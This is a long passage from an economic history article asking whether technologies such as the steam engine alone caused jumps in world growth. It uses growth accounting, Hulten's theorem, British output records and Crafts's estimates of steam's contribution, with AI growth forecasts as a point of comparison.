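# Whether new technologies alone can cause discontinuities in global economic growth

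## What would it mean for a technology alone to cause a jump in world growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten 2009) quotes estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that average world income rose by about 15% in the three centuries before 1820 and then about eightfold between 1820 and 1992. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, the move to machine production that began in eighteenth-century Britain, and people often credit the steam engine. Whether they are right matters to a current dispute, because some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could speed up growth again, perhaps tenfold.

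People who disagree about whether a technology alone can cause a jump in world growth often have different claims in mind. A technology can make the world richer without permanently raising its growth rate, and it can trigger a boom without directly contributing much of the growth.

### Output and doubling times

World economic growth is usually measured as growth in gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Gross world product also equals world population times average income because, as the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy explained in 2021, the money buyers spend becomes someone's income. Its growth rate is therefore roughly population growth plus growth in average income. If population grows by 1% a year and average income by 2%, output grows by about 3%. The distinction matters for the steam engine and earlier technologies,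 since a technique that feeds twice as many people at the old standard of living doubles gross world product without raising average income.

Doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at a given growth rate, roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which gives a doubling time of about 23 years. It is still growing near that pace, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Ten thousand years ago a doubling may have taken 3,000 years, though the figures for that period are little better than guesses. Doubling times are useful because percentage points mislead over so long a span. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% a year cuts the doubling time from 700 years to 350, while a rise from 3% to 4%, ten times as large in percentage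 points, cuts it only from 23 years to about 17.

### Splitting growth into its sources

To say how much of a country's growth came from a technology, economists start from growth accounting, which splits measured growth into parts:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Capital here means machines, buildings and other durable equipment, and labour means hours worked. The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Using them as weights assumes that each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Under that assumption, labour's share is also the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. Total factor productivity is output per unit of the combined inputs. Economists can't observe it directly, so they measure its growth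 as the output growth that remains after subtracting the capital and labour terms.

Robert Lucas's *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), for example, uses Edward Denison's earlier figures for the United States between 1909 and 1957. Output grew by 2.9% a year, capital by 2.4% and hours worked by 1.3%, and labour received about three quarters of income. Capital therefore contributed 0.6 percentage points of growth (a quarter of 2.4) and labour about 1.0. The remaining 1.3 points, a little under half of all growth, came from total factor productivity.

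Those 1.3 points include better management, shifts between industries and measurement errors as well as technology. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this leftover "a measure of our ignorance". The method also rests on demanding assumptions, which according to Hulten include a stable relation between inputs and output for the whole economy, constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output) and competitive pay for each input. Some technology is instead included in the capital term, because a new engine counts as equipment like any other.

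Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, deals with that last problem by measuring a technology's contribution to growth as two separate terms. The first is growth in the capital that embodies the technology, weighted by the income that capital earns. The second is productivity growth in supplying the technology, weighted by the technology's share of output. Gains it causes elsewhere, such as better factory layouts, are still counted in the remaining productivity growth, where they are hard to distinguish from unrelated progress.

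### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose an invention halves the cost of a service that makes up 4% of output. This frees resources worth 2% of output for other uses, so output rises by about 2%. If the invention takes 20 years to spread, a world economy growing at 3% a year would grow at about 3.1% for those 20 years and then return to 3%. It would remain about 2% larger than it would otherwise have been. This one-time gain in output is called a level effect, as distinct from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

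Lucas complained that even sophisticated writers confuse level effects with growth effects. In his example, removing trade barriers that reduce a country's output by 5%, which he considered an enormous effect, would add half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain arrived over ten years. In the standard growth model, higher saving also makes a country richer without making it grow faster in the long run. The extra machines that a richer economy builds raise the output gain from a 2% increase in productivity to about 2.7% in that model (2 divided by labour's share of three quarters), but this is still a level effect.

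*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a technology that raises growth only temporarily. Nearly all work needs light, so the gain was sizeable, but the direct boost to growth ended once every workplace had bulbs. The paper contrasts the bulb with the electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, finds use across the economy and prompts further inventions. Factories gained first by replacing belts and shafts with wires and motors, and again when their owners reorganized the work to suit. A series of overlapping technologies like the light bulb can keep growth high for a long time, though the boost from each one fades. A permanent rise in growth needs something more, and the usual candidates are technologies that make research itself cheaper, such as the microscope, which is the paper's main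 example.

Calling a technology "general-purpose" does not establish that it will cause a jump in growth. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define the class by technical traits, including a wide range of uses and the lack of close substitutes, and deliberately leave effects on the whole economy out of the definition. They point out that a surge in productivity was inevitable only in the early models of such technologies, which the modellers had built to produce one. In later models, a general-purpose technology can sustain growth without a visible surge.

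### Hulten's theorem and its limits

The calculation for the 4% service uses Hulten's theorem (Hulten 1978). When the productivity of one technology changes by a small percentage, total output changes by that percentage times the technology's weight, which is spending on the goods made with it divided by total output. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) applies the theorem to world output. In its example, a technology with a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive. The theorem gives a loss of 2%, and the full calculation gives 2.2%.

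The theorem is a strong reason to doubt that one invention can raise the world's growth rate much, because few technologies have a large weight. But it is exact only for tiny changes, and people ask about steam or AI because they expect larger ones. For example, halving the cost of the 4% service is the same as doubling its productivity, but the formula gives a gain of 2% if we use the 50% cost saving and 4% if we use the 100% rise in productivity. The right answer depends on how buyers respond. Output rises by just over 2% if they go on using the service in fixed proportion to everything else, and by 2.8% if they keep spending the same share of income on it.

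This matters when the changes are large. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used a version of the theorem to estimate that AI would add no more than about 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same kind of formula and got 20%, by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and a projected productivity boost of 175%. If that boost means 2.75 times as much work per hour, labour costs fall by 64%, and using 64% in the formula reduces the gain to about 7%. Most of the gap between the two papers' estimates comes from different assumptions about what AI will do, but a good part of the 20% comes from applying a rule for small changes to a very large one. The 0.66%, 20% and 7% figures are all level effects.

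The theorem can also fail because spending shares can understate how much the rest of the economy depends on something. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, observe that electricity production in the United States has about the same sales share as the retailer Walmart, roughly 3% of output, though a large failure of the power supply would surely do far more damage than one at Walmart. Monopoly and taxes also break the rule, since they make what an input costs differ from what it contributes, and a new technology may then move resources to where they are worth more. Most important here, the calculation takes every other technology as given. An invention that leads to further inventions can have effects that its own share of spending does not reflect.

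### Four tests for a discontinuity

A discontinuity in growth here means a lasting rise in trend growth that is large relative to past variation and happens quickly compared with the time the economy previously took to double. A discontinuity in the world economy's growth must also be worldwide.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research project AI Impacts, measures a jump in a technical record by how many years of progress at the old rate happen at once. It classes jumps of ten to a hundred years as moderate discontinuities and anything above that as large. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend. A jump in performance does not always lead to a jump in the things people care about. The same investigation found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin. The measure is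 also hard to apply to economic output, because a hundred years of progress is a 19-fold increase in an economy growing at 3% a year but only a 7% increase in one that doubles every thousand years. In both cases, it describes a jump in the level of output rather than its growth rate.

*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) counts an acceleration when a country's growth per person rises by at least two percentage points, to at least 3.5% a year, for eight years, and carries income above its earlier peak. Fixed thresholds like these can miss important cases. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* notes that India has grown impressively since the early 1990s but never passes this test, because its growth never rose by two points over eight years. Two points would also be far too high a threshold for a world economy that once grew by a fraction of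 a percent a year, so it is better to judge a jump in world growth against past variation.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of speed that adjusts to the period. Growth passes if output doubles in some number of years before it has ever completed a doubling in four times as many. If the fastest doubling on record had taken 20 years, output would have to double in under five, growing 14% a year or more, without first completing a doubling of intermediate length. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examined estimates of gross world product and found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, where the data are sparse. The test is severe enough that the Industrial Revolution does not pass, so a rise can fail it and still be fast by the standards of the preceding centuries.

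A rise in growth has to outlast the spread of the technology. Otherwise, it may only reflect a one-time move to a higher level of output. Eight years is too short to tell. Of the 69 national accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for longer, only 37 still had growth of 2% or more in the next decade. Theory suggests waiting even longer. With the American figures above, an economy that is off its long-run path closes half the gap in about eleven years, so building new capital after a one-time improvement can keep growth above trend for decades. The test also has to exclude recoveries. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu do this in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) by comparing output with its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash would not count.

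For a technology to cause a jump in world growth, it has to speed up growth across much of the world economy. Sudden accelerations in single countries are common, and a typical country has about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any decade, but they usually have little effect on world growth. If a country with 3% of world output speeds up by five percentage points, world growth rises by 0.15 points. World growth can also rise through catch-up growth, in which countries grow fast by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. Open Philanthropy attributes the rise in world growth between 1900 and 1960 to catch-up growth, since income per person in the leading countries grew at a fairly constant rate. Such a rise reflects the spread of old technologies at least as much as the arrival of a new one.

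### What "alone" can mean

In the strictest sense, a technology acts alone if it is sufficient, meaning it would raise growth in any society that received it, whatever that society's laws, skills, prices and other machines. A single society that had the technology but did not grow faster would refute this claim. General-purpose technologies are unlikely to meet this standard almost by definition, because Bekar and colleagues list dependence on a cluster of supporting technologies as one of their characteristics. Computers, for example, depend on chips.

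A more modest claim is that the technology is a trigger: other conditions are already in place, but without the technology the rise would not have come when it did. This is probably what most people have in mind when they credit steam. It is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and because any condition that arrives last can look like the cause. Triggers have been hard to identify even in single countries. Hausmann and colleagues found that most economic reforms set off no acceleration and that most accelerations had no link to the standard explanations. What starts a surge can also differ from what sustains it. In their study, external shocks tended to produce surges that died out, while reform was a better predictor of lasting ones.

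Under the remaining reading, which is about accounting, a technology alone causes a jump if it makes up most of the measured rise in growth. An advantage of this reading is that we can calculate the answer. But Crafts warns that the calculation does not show how much faster growth was because of the technology, since without it people would have invested in something else, or perhaps invested less.

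Growth accounting can attribute much less or much more of a rise in growth to a technology than the technology caused. Suppose growth rises from 1% to 2% and growth accounting attributes 0.2 points of the increase to a new engine. The engine fails on the accounting reading, but it may still have triggered the rise if the other 0.8 points came from mines and factories that nobody would have built without it. Suppose instead that the engine contributes 0.8 points, but that without it investors would have put their money into canals and water wheels and added 0.7 points. The engine then accounts for most of the measured rise but caused only 0.1 points of it. Crafts finds that steam's measured contribution was very small before 1830, which is strong evidence that steam didn't make up the bulk of Britain's early acceleration but doesn't settle whether steam triggered it.

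## How suddenly did growth speed up, in Britain and in the world?

Machine production began in Britain, so if one invention made growth jump anywhere, the jump should appear first in British output. Britain also has one of the longest national output records, with annual estimates going back to 1270. In most of these estimates, growth speeds up over about two centuries, and the first rise comes before any of the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution. World growth rose later and took more than a century to reach its peak.

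### The British record since 1270

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes how he and his co-authors built the estimates. They calculated farm output from acreage, yields and animal numbers, taken first from the accounts of medieval manors, then from inventories of dead farmers' estates, and then from the accounts of later farms. For industry they used sources such as wool export records and a reconstruction of all the country's blast furnaces. Some parts of the estimates are weaker, because no farm records cover the years 1492 to 1553 and the team had to infer farm output from prices and wages. It also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population. The figures cover England until 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

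The table gives average growth in percent a year for selected periods.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.51 | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 | 2.08 |

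Output per person grew no faster in the first half of the nineteenth century than it had after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, or after the Civil War of the 1640s. In both earlier periods, however, output per person grew while population was falling, which left more land and equipment for each survivor, and growth of that kind can't continue for long. In the nineteenth century output per person rose while population grew by more than 1% a year, which had not happened before. Total output growth therefore sped up much more clearly, from 0.49% a year to 2.08% within about a century.

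Population matters because pre-industrial England was at least roughly Malthusian, meaning that population growth absorbed gains in output and kept income per person near its old level. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that the old economy could support population growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. Between 1770 and 1820 population grew by 1.13% a year, which left Britain with about 35% more people than that limit allowed. Crafts calculates that this would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier times, but real earnings rose by about 12%. Slow growth in living standards before 1820 is therefore compatible with a considerable improvement in the economy's productive capacity.

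### How certain are the dates?

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight trend lines to the logarithm of output per person, so the slope of each line is a growth rate. They estimate that trend growth was 0.03% a year before 1663 (95% range 0.00 to 0.06), 0.84% from 1663 to 1707 (0.68 to 1.00), 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 (0.21 to 0.33), and 1.03% from 1822 to 1913 (0.97 to 1.09). At the first rate, output per person would take more than 2,000 years to double, and at the last, about 68. The first acceleration came a century before James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, and growth then slowed during the decades when most of the famous inventors were at work.

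The Black Death is a good example of a level effect. Crafts and Mills find that it raised output per person by a lasting 36%, but trend growth was 0.03% a year both before and after.

Their narrow ranges make the timing look more certain than it is. They chose the dates of the breaks by eye, starting from the history written by Broadberry's team, and calculated the ranges on the assumption that those dates were right. When they used a flexible smoothed trend instead, the standard error on growth was about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant. Incomes clearly rose, but annual output was too erratic to date the change precisely.

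Even for total output, the evidence favours a gradual build-up in growth over a jump in the 1780s. Crafts and Mills estimate trend growth of 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and 2.04% from 1782, which shortened the doubling time from nearly 120 years to 34. But a curved trend fits the years after 1781 better than a straight one. On that curve, growth rises for about 75 years, to a peak of 2.27% in 1857, and then declines.

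### Did productivity jump around 1800?

In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Gregory Clark makes the main case for a sharp break. He argues that efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, and that in England this seems to have happened within 50 years of 1800. Clark estimates national income by adding up wages, rents and the earnings of capital, whereas Broadberry's team adds up what each sector produced. In Clark's series, incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier, so nearly all the growth came afterwards.

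Broadberry objects that Clark used data on daily wages and assumed that people worked the same number of days every year. If people worked more days over the centuries, annual incomes rose even though daily wages did not. Most direct evidence supports a long rise in days worked after the Black Death, though its size is disputed. But even if the objection is right, it doesn't show that technology caused the early growth. Working more days raises output, but the number of days in a year is limited, so this can raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

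Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to settle the matter with a method that needs little more than wages and population. Land was a fixed factor, an input that people could not expand along with output, so each extra worker added less than the one before. In the simplest version of their model:

log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

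The number α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. The Black Death helps to estimate it, because the plague cut population for reasons unrelated to wages. Given α, any change in wages that population does not explain counts as a change in productivity. For example, if α is 0.5 and population grows by 10% while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 5%.

Between 1300 and 1450, the population of England halved and real wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown much in those three centuries, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. The full model estimates productivity growth of zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (with a 95% range of 1% to 4%) and about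 5% a decade from 1810 (3% to 8%). It puts productivity 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Clark's series shows it roughly unchanged. The wage data are mostly Clark's own, so the disagreement is largely about how to interpret stable wages when population is rising.

The date of 1600 is about 60 years before the first break in output per person that Crafts and Mills found. The two findings are compatible, because population growth of about 0.5% a year in the first half of the seventeenth century could have absorbed the early gains. By either date, growth began well before Watt. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that it also began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and which some economists credit with starting growth. Their estimates rest on strong assumptions, chiefly that employers paid workers what the last worker added to output and that the wages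 of unskilled builders represent wages in general. Using farm workers' or craftsmen's wages instead gives similar results.

Their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 depends heavily on how they treat land. It is 16% a decade, about 1.5% a year, if they hold land's importance fixed, but 5% a decade if they let it change. They estimate that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% in 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. In that case, much of the faster growth came from escaping the land constraint, which the model does not count as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues credit coal-fired steam engines, which supplied energy without fields for horses or woods for fuel. But they infer the change from rents, capital and wages, with no data on engines, so their estimate does not separate the effect of steam from that of coal burned for heat or imported food. It does show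 that a technology that removes a bottleneck could matter a great deal even if measured productivity growth stays modest.

### Why historians lowered the estimates for 1760 to 1830

Until the 1980s, the standard figures for British growth showed something closer to a jump. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates, then the usual reference, put growth in output per worker at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts now uses a figure of 0.31%. Most of the revision comes from work that he and C. Knick Harley did separately in the early 1980s and combined in 1992.

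Crafts and Harley mainly objected to the weights used in earlier estimates. Between 1770 and 1815, output of cotton goods grew about 23-fold, or 7% a year, and iron output grew 4.5-fold. Most other industries grew by between 40% and 200% over the same period, so an index of industrial output depends on how much weight cotton receives. An older index by Walther Hoffmann assigned the average growth of the measured industries to those without data, which in effect doubled cotton's weight from 6% to 12%. If the rest of industry grew by 1.5% a year, that change alone raises measured industrial growth from about 1.8% to 2.2%. Deane and Cole gave too much weight to overseas trade, which was booming partly because of wars and the growth of colonial populations. With better weights, Crafts and Harley put industrial growth at about 1.5% a year from 1770 to 1815 and 3.0% from 1815 to 1841.

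Industry was only about a third of the economy. Its share of output was 35% in 1759 and 33% in 1801, by Broadberry's figures. The share fell slightly, even though industry was growing faster than farming, because industrial products became cheaper. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers. Cotton transformed Lancashire long before it could have much effect on the national growth rate.

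Other economic historians strongly disputed the revision. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that Crafts and Harley had simply assumed slow progress in trades with poor records, including much of the service sector, and that the statistics missed improvements in quality. Peter Temin added that Britain exported a wide range of other manufactures, from pottery to soap, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which a fast-growing population and limited farmland lead a country to export many kinds of manufactures anyway. Temin's point is good evidence that invention extended beyond two industries, but it doesn't show how fast the whole economy grew.

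The lower figures have held up since. Crafts and Harley's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, and the newer estimates by Broadberry's team give 38%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the newer industrial series for those years builds on the Crafts-Harley index. Historians calculate backwards from mid-nineteenth-century incomes, which they know fairly well, so lower growth after 1760 means that Britain was already richer in 1760 than earlier estimates implied. More of the growth must therefore have happened before 1760, and the newer studies have since found evidence of it.

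### What the faster growth consisted of

Growth accounts also show gradual change. In the accounts Crafts compiled in the 1990s, total factor productivity did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 0.75% from 1831 to 1873. Output growth rose from 0.6% to 1.7% and then 2.4% over the same periods. His 2020 accounts, which use the new output series and count land separately, start higher and rise less. In these, productivity grew by 0.32% a year in 1770–1800, 0.38% in 1800–30 and 0.64% in 1830–60. A second method, which adds up growth in wages, profits and rents, should in principle give identical answers, but it gives 0.35%, 0.54% and 0.83%. The error is therefore probably at least 0.2 percentage points, about as large as some of the changes between periods.

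In the 2020 accounts, output growth rose by 1.1 percentage points between 1770–1800 and 1830–60. Faster growth of capital contributed about 0.6 points of this, productivity 0.3 and labour 0.2, while land slightly reduced the total. More than half of the rise came from building more machines, railways and other equipment. Some of that investment was a response to inventions, so technology may still have caused half of the rise or more. But these figures do show that inventions did not immediately make existing workers and equipment much more productive.

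Broadberry's accounts differ by counting schooling as a separate input. They put productivity growth at 0.49% a year between the 1640s and the 1690s, faster than the 0.31% between the 1690s and the 1830s, a period that includes Watt's steam engine. For the 1830s to the 1860s his table gives 0.36%, but subtracting the listed contributions of the inputs from growth leaves about 0.65%, close to Crafts's figure.

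Crafts (2021) reviews this research in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* and concludes that growth in Britain accelerated gradually, with no "take-off". Industry itself did change quickly. According to Broadberry, growth in output per industrial worker rose from 0.3% a year in 1700–59 to 0.6% in 1759–1801 and 1.2% in 1801–51. The change in the mills by 1830 could fairly be called a revolution, but most people worked elsewhere.

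### From one country to the world

Britain produced about 5% of world output in the early nineteenth century. Its output growth rose by 1.6 percentage points between the first half of the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth, which would have added only about 0.08 points to world growth. That change is too small to see in the world data of the period.

A country's effect on world growth increases with its share of world output. If a country with 5% of world output grows two percentage points faster than the rest of the world for 35 years, its output doubles relative to everyone else's, so its share rises to nearly 10%. Its faster growth then adds about 0.2 points to world growth, up from 0.1. But world growth rises by two points only when countries producing nearly all of the world's output speed up as Britain did. Angus Maddison's estimates show that this took a long time.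 The table gives approximate growth in percent a year.

| Period | World output | World output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The early figures are rough. Maddison had no benchmark year between 1700 and 1820, so the apparent break in 1820 partly reflects which years he used. But the overall change is too large to doubt. Globechart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, a secondary compilation of Maddison-type data, gives average world income as $467 in the year 1000, $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020, in 2011 dollars. Income therefore grew about 0.1% a year for eight centuries and 1.3% a year for the last two.

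Growth in world output per person peaked between 1950 and 1973, rising from 0.9% a year to 2.9% before falling to 1.3%. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, notes that output per person in the United States, the richest country, has grown by a steady 2% a year for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Nearly all of the rise and fall in world growth must therefore have come from countries behind the frontier.

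Roughly two points of the 4.9% came from population growth, two from growth at the frontier's pace, and nearly one from other countries closing the gap. That last figure understates catch-up growth, which may also explain much of the first 2% a year in poorer countries. Some of the fast growth was recovery from war. Broadberry thinks this is the best way to understand the very fast growth of Germany and Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, and both countries later settled at the 1.5% to 2% typical of rich countries. Germany also still had nearly a quarter of its workers on farms in 1950, but only 7% by 1973. Moving people from farms to more productive jobs gives output a one-time boost.

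### How slowly technologies spread

World growth would have risen faster if other countries had taken up new methods sooner. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) distinguishes between when a technology first reaches a country and how intensively people use it afterwards. A country with one power station has electricity, but too little to affect its economy much. Differences in arrival dates mattered most until about 1900, after which differences in intensity became more important.

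They measure intensity using data on 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. The data include quantities such as electricity produced or telephones in use per person. Because kilowatt-hours and telephones are not comparable, the researchers convert each country's gap with the United States into years. A country's usage lag in a given year is the number of years since the United States last used the technology that little. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years.

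Across ten major production technologies, these lags were often as long as the lags in income, and countries behind in one technology tended to be behind in the others. This pattern suggests that the obstacles are general, such as a lack of skills or capital, rather than specific to particular machines, but it doesn't show whether slow adoption keeps countries poor or results from their poverty. Comin and Mestieri also cite a study of cotton mills around 1910, when mills in many countries already had modern equipment. Most of the difference in productivity between countries came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms.

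If new methods spread slowly, growth can jump suddenly in each country but rise gradually for the world. Suppose growth jumps by two percentage points in every country that adopts a set of new methods, and that countries producing a tenth of world output adopt them every 15 years. World growth then rises in steps of 0.2 points and takes 135 years from the first step to the last to gain the full two points. A smooth world record is therefore weak evidence against sudden jumps in single countries, though the British record shows little sign of one either.

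### The four tests applied

Britain's total output grew by 2.08% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, against at most 0.81% in any half-century before the 1750s in Broadberry's figures. That passes the test of size, but growth in output per person fails it, because output per person had grown slightly faster after the Civil War. Total output also passes the basic test of speed, since its growth rate roughly quadrupled in about a century, less than the nearly 120 years output took to double at the old rate. It fails Christiano's stricter version. With a doubling time of 34 years, Britain would pass only if output had never before doubled in under 136 years, and English output had doubled in about 110 years from the 1550s.

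Britain's faster growth also lasted long after the country had finished installing the machines of the Industrial Revolution, with output per person rising by an average of 1.3% a year between 1870 and 2018. But the sources of growth changed. In accounts that treat better schooling as an input, productivity grew by only 0.1% a year between 1873 and 1913, and growth came mainly from more capital and more skilled labour. By the twentieth century Britain was also borrowing technology from countries that had overtaken it, so the persistence of British growth is not evidence that steam or cotton machinery could have sustained it.

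World growth easily passes the test of size, having risen from about 0.3% a year before 1820 to 2.1% by 1870–1913 and around 3% in recent decades. The change was also fast by the old standard, since most of the rise to 2.1% came within about a century, while output growing at 0.3% takes more than 200 years to double. The rise has also lasted. But much of the world had not sped up by 1870, and growth became widespread only during the twentieth century. That timing makes its spread hard to attribute to any single invention, because electricity and the car were by then available alongside the steam engine, and many of the countries that were speeding up adopted all three within a few decades.

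## How much did steam power add to growth?

Steam power added almost nothing to British growth in the sixty years after Watt's patent of 1769. It added most between 1850 and 1870, and more than half of that came from railways. These results come from a study by Crafts that most economic historians now accept, though recent work suggests that it undercounts the engines in use.

### How Crafts measured it

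Crafts applied his two-part method to growth in output per worker. Capital deepening, the part that comes from more steam equipment per worker, is easier to measure. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from steam engines made up 2.2% of national income, so capital deepening added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth.

The other part is productivity growth in supplying steam power. Nobody recorded this directly, so Crafts inferred it from the social saving, which is the resources saved by supplying the same amount of power with newer engines. Including coal, labour, interest and wear, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Britain used about 9.659 million horsepower in 1910, and supplying it at the 1870 cost would have taken an extra £37.7 million (£3.9 × 9.659 million), or 1.84% of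 national output. Spread over 40 years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, which brings the total for engines to 0.14.

The social saving overstates the gain because it assumes that factories would have bought just as much power at twice the price. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, calculates that when a price halves and buyers keep spending the same total, the gain is 69% of the social saving. That would reduce the 1.84% to about 1.3%. The costs are also those of a textile mill in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, so they are only a rough guide to the rest of the country.

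### Small before 1830, largest after 1850

The table gives steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, in percentage points a year. Crafts covered engines and railways in the 2003 version of the study and added steamships in the version published in 2004.

| Period | Engines | Railways | Engines and railways | With steamships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
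| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

According to Crafts's 2020 figures, output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860. Steam contributed 0.02 percentage points a year in the first period and about 0.27 in the second, based on an average of the table's figures for the later period. Steam therefore accounts for hardly any of the growth before 1830 but about two-fifths of the acceleration after it, which is a large share for one technology.

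The boost to growth from railways faded. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, when investors were building the first main lines, by 5.9% in the next twenty years, and by only 0.4% after 1870. By then the network was largely in place, and its contribution to growth fell from 0.26 percentage points to 0.07. Stationary engines did better because engineers kept finding ways to burn less coal. Steam's total contribution fell by only 0.1 percentage points after 1870, which is evidence against some economists' view that the exhaustion of steam caused a slowdown in late Victorian growth.

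Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth in Britain than computers added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Its direct effect on world growth was much smaller, about 0.04 percentage points even if Britain produced a tenth of world output.

### Why steam took so long

Crafts took the horsepower figures from a count by the historian John Kanefsky. The costs in this table are in each year's prices, and the last row combines horsepower for 1907 with the cost for 1910.

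| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907–10 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, and steam engines then made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, as fast as it did after 1870. But income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income in the earlier period, so this added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.09 after 1870.

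Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Thomas Newcomen's early eighteenth-century engine needed about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, so it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was nearly free. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, but it worked at low pressure, and its costs barely changed between 1800 and the late 1830s. High-pressure engines reduced coal use to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

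Engineers in Cornwall were already using high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive for the tin mines there. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year, a tiny sum for the national economy. Lancashire's mill owners did not copy them because their own coal was much cheaper, they needed steady power for spinning, and the new engines cost more to install. High pressure became economical in the mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, and engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked.

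Steamships also had to carry coal in place of cargo, and in 1870 they could not profitably sail further than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, better engines and steel hulls had made steam voyages from Britain to the Far East profitable.

The price of coal affected the spread of steam power, as did the design of engines. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, found only 16 engines in the farming county of Suffolk in 1837. Steam power in the county then doubled every six or seven years, well before high-pressure steam was common in industry. Bottomley links this growth to improvements in coastal shipping that made coal cheaper.

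### What would have been lost without steam?

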